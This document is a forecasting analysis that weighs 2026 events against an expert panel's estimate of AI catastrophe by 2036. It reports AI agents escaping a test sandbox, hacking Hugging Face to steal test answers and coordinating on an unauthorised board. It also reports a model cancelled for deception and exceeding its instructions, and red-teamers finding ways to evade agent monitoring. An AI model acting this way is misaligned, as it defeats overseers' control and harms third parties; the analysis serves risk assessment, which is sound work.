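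### What the events of 2026 are worth

LEAP's experts had all answered by June 10, 2026, so their estimates already reflect what they knew by then. To justify moving away from 0.8% without counting the same evidence twice, a forecaster needs later news, or older news the experts had missed.

AI's progress since June, especially in mathematics, is relevant to whether superintelligence arrives within the decade, but the panel's scenario forecasts limit how far it can raise the estimate. Interpolated to 2036, the experts' medians are 2.2% if progress to 2030 is rapid and 0.36% if it is slow. Leaving out the middle scenario, a 24% weight on rapid progress reproduces the overall estimate of 0.8%. Todd found that AI experts underestimated progress over the past 18 months, though by less than superforecasters did, which is a good reason to raise that weight. Raising it to 60% gives an estimate of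 1.5%, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1.8. Certainty of rapid progress gives 2.2% and a ratio of 2.8, so an expert who accepts the panel's scenario figures can't reach 5% from evidence of faster capability progress alone.

An earlier group of sceptics thought capability mattered even less. McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters in 2023 how their estimate of extinction by 2100 would change if AI reached parity with human intelligence before 2040. On average, they said it wouldn't change. A few AI experts who were worried about extinction said they would multiply theirs by 1.4.

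#### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them in an isolated environment with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models got around the controls, reached the internet, and broke into the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that they did it to steal the answers to the test.

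METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the attack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on an unauthorised message board. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack. Its models had begun communicating in unexpected ways in May.

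This is evidence about control. To turn it into a likelihood ratio, a forecaster has to imagine two worlds, one heading for an AI catastrophe by 2036 and one not, and estimate how likely such a breach would have been by now in each. If the estimates are 60% and 40%, the ratio is 1.5.

A much larger ratio is hard to justify, because a breach like this could easily happen in a safe world too. OpenAI was deliberately measuring hacking ability with safeguards off, and it concluded in its report that the guardrails in its released products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. Reward hacking, in which a model finds unintended ways to score well, is also a common problem in training. But a ratio of 1 would be hard to defend too. The isolated environment that OpenAI had built to contain these models failed. The company had also missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the breach, and this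 is more worrying than any one software flaw if future systems are more capable.

The breach is much weaker evidence about whether AI would kill everyone. Gowers used to argue that an AI would need wants of its own before it could want to kill everyone, and recently wrote that he had been unaware of some of the incident's "more disturbing aspects". The agents broke into another company in pursuit of a test score, so a system can do damage without being hostile to people. To conclude that AI would cause human extinction, one would also have to show that some goal would require removing everyone and that the system could do it.

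#### A model that OpenAI didn't release

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within an authorised task and one of reporting what it had done.

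This evidence points both ways. A newer model is more likely to deceive more than its predecessor if alignment is hard, but a company is more likely to catch the problem in tests and cancel a launch if developers keep control. If the increased deception is 1.5 times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one, and the cancelled launch is two-thirds as likely, the combined likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

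McCaslin and colleagues had asked whether, by 2030, a leading company would publicly report that one of its most advanced systems had behaved deceptively, or an inquiry into an AI incident would reach a similar conclusion. OpenAI's statement seems to qualify. The superforecasters had given this a 32% chance and expected it to multiply their probability of extinction by 3.2 on average. The worried experts expected it to multiply theirs by only 1.1, because they already thought it likely, giving it a 66% chance.

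The 3.2 can't simply be used in a calculation for LEAP. Earlier reports of models deceiving their testers arguably met the condition already, and if so, the panel had taken them into account by June. The average is also slightly above 3.1 (1/0.32), the limit for anyone who gave the event a 32% chance. That can happen without anyone being inconsistent if a few people gave the event a low probability and made a very large revision, but it means 3.2 doesn't describe a typical superforecaster.

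#### Gaps in OpenAI's monitoring

METR's October report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describes a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. When they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

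A ratio of 1.1 is more reasonable for these gaps than the 1.3 they might have if considered alone, because July's breach had already given good reason to think the monitoring was weak. The ratio should compare how likely the gaps were in each world given that the breach had happened. OpenAI also let outsiders look for the gaps and closed some of them, which is mildly reassuring.

#### The combined effect

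The ratios below are illustrative judgements. The low and high columns give values that an informed person could defend.

| Evidence since June 2026 | Step it bears on | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gains | superintelligence arrives | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Breach of Hugging Face | developers lose control | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra | developers lose control | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
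| Monitoring gaps, given the breach | developers lose control | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Product | | 0.9 | 3.0 | 12 |
| Global catastrophe by 2036, starting from 0.8% | | 0.7% | 2.3% | 8.7% |
| Extinction by 2036, starting from 0.15% | | 0.14% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

With the central values, the events of 2026 roughly triple the panel's estimate. They raise the probability of a global catastrophe to 5% only if most of the ratios are near the top of their ranges, and even then the probability of extinction stays below 5%. The values in the high column are also too high when combined, because three of the four items are about the same company and share some causes.

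Nothing in the table bears on the step where everyone dies. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that worry experts, people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. The events of 2026 provide more evidence about the start of each path than about its end. The Forecasting Research Institute found LEAP's forecasters divided over whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity. The 2023 groups disagreed about whether some evidence on lethality should raise or lower their estimates. If a panel of biologists judged extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap to make, the superforecasters would multiply their estimate of extinction from AI by 1.9 on average, and the worried experts by 0.8. Only five of those experts answered, so the 0.8 may be noise.

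### Two written cases

A forecaster who wants to defend a figure between 5% and 10% needs more than the news of 2026. Here is a strong version of the case:

> I put the probability that AI causes the death of every human being by December 31, 2036 at 6.7%. A war or pandemic counts if it wouldn't have happened without AI. I give superintelligence a 75% chance of arriving by then, because AI has advanced faster than most experts forecast. If it arrives, I give its developers a 35% chance of losing control of it. Hubinger says his own company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test after weeks of missed warnings. If they lose control, I give a 35% chance that everyone dies, because an intelligent system, unlike a disease, can look for survivors. If everyone dies, I give a 75% chance that the last death comes before the deadline. Multiplying these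 gives 6.9%. I also see a 10% chance that this is the wrong way to think about the problem, in which case I would say 5%, and the weighted average is 6.7%.

A sceptic can answer in the same form:

> I put the same event at 0.7%. I give superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, because a system can be brilliant at mathematics without being better than people at nearly everything. I give its developers a 10% chance of losing control, because July's breach happened with safeguards off, OpenAI's tests stopped a worse model before release, and outsiders found the gaps in its monitoring while there was still time to fix them. I give a 10% chance that everyone then dies, because the system would need both a reason to kill people in every remote place on Earth and the means to reach them. With 60% for the timing, these multiply to 0.24%. I too allow a 10% chance that the model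 is wrong, with a 5% risk if it is, which raises the total to 0.7%.

Both forecasters also give a range for each input:

| Input | High case | Range | Low case | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives by the end of 2036 | 75% | 50–90% | 40% | 20–70% |
| Developers lose control of it | 35% | 20–50% | 10% | 5–20% |
| Everyone dies as a result | 35% | 15–60% | 10% | 3–20% |
| The last death comes in time | 75% | 60–90% | 60% | 50–70% |
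| Product | 6.9% | 0.9–24% | 0.24% | 0.015–2.0% |
| With the allowance for a wrong model | 6.7% | 1.3–22% | 0.7% | 0.5–2.3% |

The overall ranges are wide because their endpoints set every input to its lowest or highest value at once. The ranges overlap between 1.3% and 2.3%, so someone who finds both arguments reasonable could choose an estimate there and keep every input within the range its author considers possible.

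Accepting either case means accepting other claims too. The high case implies a 26% chance that developers lose control of a superintelligence by the end of 2036, and at least a 6.7% chance of a global catastrophe from AI. Anyone who finds 26% implausible has to lower one of the first two inputs. Anyone who accepts the low case has to believe that, nine times out of ten, people would keep control of a system better than the best humans at nearly everything, although nobody has ever had to control one.

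Recent evidence alone also falls far short of justifying the high case. Moving from the panel's implied 0.15% to 6.7% requires a likelihood ratio of about 48, but the central estimate for the events since June is 3. The remaining factor of 16 has to come from disagreeing with the panel about older arguments, such as the one that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to remove people. That disagreement may be right, since a panel's members can all be wrong, but anyone defending the high case should not attribute this factor to recent events.

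The low case requires a ratio of only about 5, so it is easier to reconcile with the panel. That is an advantage only if the panel is roughly right.

The weak point of the sceptic's estimate is the allowance for a wrong model, which contributes 0.5 of the 0.7 percentage points. If the sceptic put the risk under a wrong model above about 8%, the total would exceed 1%. A sceptic who leaves out the allowance and reports 0.24% is claiming to be almost certain that the four steps describe the danger correctly, and should explain that certainty.

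Lower figures need evidence too. An expert who wants to move from LEAP's 0.8% for a global catastrophe to 0.1% must find evidence that is eight times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. The most reassuring entry in the table of 2026 events is the low value for the cancelled release, a ratio of 0.7. Reaching 0.1% would take about six independent pieces of evidence as reassuring as that. The expert could instead start from a lower base rate, but would then have to defend the choice of reference class.

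### How the figures score

The table applies the seven requirements to both written cases and to three published figures: Hubinger's "above 10%", LEAP's expert median and AIRO's median of four AI models.

| Requirement | Hubinger | LEAP | AIRO | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event and deadline | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Repeatable derivation | no | partly | partly | yes | yes |
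| Agreement with other figures | can't tell | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| Evidence with likelihood ratios | no | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Method tested on related questions | no | partly | partly | no | no |
| Range and main inputs | no | partly | partly | yes | yes |
| Observations named in advance | no | partly | partly | not yet | not yet |

Hubinger stated the event and deadline clearly, but he gave no upper limit and no rule for deciding whether AI caused a war or a pandemic. The omissions are understandable in a short reply, and he could fix most of them in an afternoon. Until he does, nobody can tell whether he disagrees with LEAP about when superintelligence will arrive, whether people can control it, or what it would do.

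LEAP and AIRO define their events well, but neither is about extinction or ends in 2036. Using either figure to argue for or against "five to ten per cent" therefore requires converting it, which adds assumptions. Their scenario figures can partly substitute for likelihood ratios, since they show how much the estimate would rise if progress were faster.

Anyone with the same AI models could repeat AIRO's procedure, and each model lists its main sources, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But the result isn't easy to examine, because a reader who thinks a model has overestimated the chance of losing control can't change that estimate and see how the total changes, as they can with the written cases.

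AIRO's models have a good record on ordinary questions, but Alexander writes that researchers still have to learn how this success "decays" as the questions become less conventional. Few questions are less conventional than whether an unprecedented catastrophe will happen. LEAP gets the same mark because experts have a mixed record of forecasting AI progress and no record of forecasting catastrophe.

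Gold's complaint that no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI points to a failure on the same requirement, and it counts against 0.7% as much as against 6.7%. Forecasting smaller events with the same kind of chain as in the two cases could start to build a record. The forecasts could cover, for instance, the chance that a company's agents escape from a test in 2027, that another organisation notices before the company does, and that the damage exceeds $1 million. Such events are common enough that the forecasts could be scored within a few years.

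The two written cases get identical marks on the requirements, although one figure is more than nine times the other. The requirements are a good way to identify figures that nobody can check, but they can't be used to choose between two checkable figures, which requires examining the inputs.

### The inputs that matter most

Before any allowance for the model being wrong, the high estimate is 29 times the low one. Replacing the low case's inputs for arrival and timing with the high case's raises the low estimate only from 0.24% to 0.56%. Replacing its inputs for losing control and for everyone dying instead raises it to 2.9%. Disagreement about AI timelines gets most of the attention, but it therefore affects the estimate far less than disagreement about those last two steps.

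The high case also depends on one of these inputs, the chance that everyone dies after a loss of control, being right to within about a factor of two. With everything else fixed, the total stays between 5% and 10% only if that chance is between about 25% and 54%. At 15%, which its author considers possible, the total is 3.2%. Nothing that happened in 2026 determines this chance nearly that precisely.

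### What should change the estimates by 2029

One observation that already has a date is the best AI system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In September 2026, AIRO's models forecast a score of 176 on March 10, 2027. Forecasting Research Institute reported that when each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimate for 2030 rose only from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Such a small change, for a score the models gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded, is another sign that capability news alone won't settle the argument.

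Government action is harder to interpret. LEAP's median expert gives a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. A restriction could show that governments are able to respond, which should lower the estimate of catastrophe, or that AI has become dangerous enough to need one, which should raise it. A forecaster who wants to use a restriction as evidence has to decide beforehand which way it would move the estimate, because otherwise they can read it as confirming whatever they already believed.

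Better signals would bear directly on control and lethality. By the end of 2029, both forecasters should raise their estimates if:

- an AI system escapes its developer's control outside a test, with normal safeguards on, and stays free for more than a week;
- independent testers find that a leading system can copy itself and prevent people from shutting it down;
- an accident or attack that depends on AI kills thousands of people, and governments fail to prevent a similar one.

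They should lower them if:

- outside testers repeatedly fail to make new leading models deceive their developers or avoid monitoring;
- researchers can predict from a model's internal workings when it will disobey, and their predictions hold up in models they haven't seen;
- AI capabilities stall for two years, so that superintelligence before 2036 looks much less likely.

Naming the direction is only half of the requirement. Each forecaster also has to say how likely the observation is and how far it would move them, and the possible results have to average to the present estimate. For the escape that lasts more than a week, the two might write:

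| | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Chance of such an escape by the end of 2029 | 30% | 10% |
| Estimate if it happens | 11% | 3% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 4.9% | 0.5% |

The escape would have a likelihood ratio of 1.7 for the worried forecaster and 4.3 for the sceptic, who expected it less, so it would shrink the gap between them from a factor of nine to a factor of four.

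People are not used to making such conditional estimates. McCaslin and colleagues found that even skilled forecasters often gave incoherent ones at first, and nobody yet knows how accurate these estimates are. No single observation is likely to be decisive. The question that the superforecasters found most informative was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without an effective response. It reached only 6.3% of the theoretical maximum on the study's measure of informativeness, partly because they gave such an event a 6% chance of happening.

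The passage of time will also be weak evidence. Suppose the high case's 75% chance of superintelligence is spread evenly over the ten years to the end of 2036. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, the chance that it arrives in the remaining seven years is still 68%. But by the figures in the table, three years without an escape would lower the estimate to 4.9%, just below the range of "five to ten per cent".
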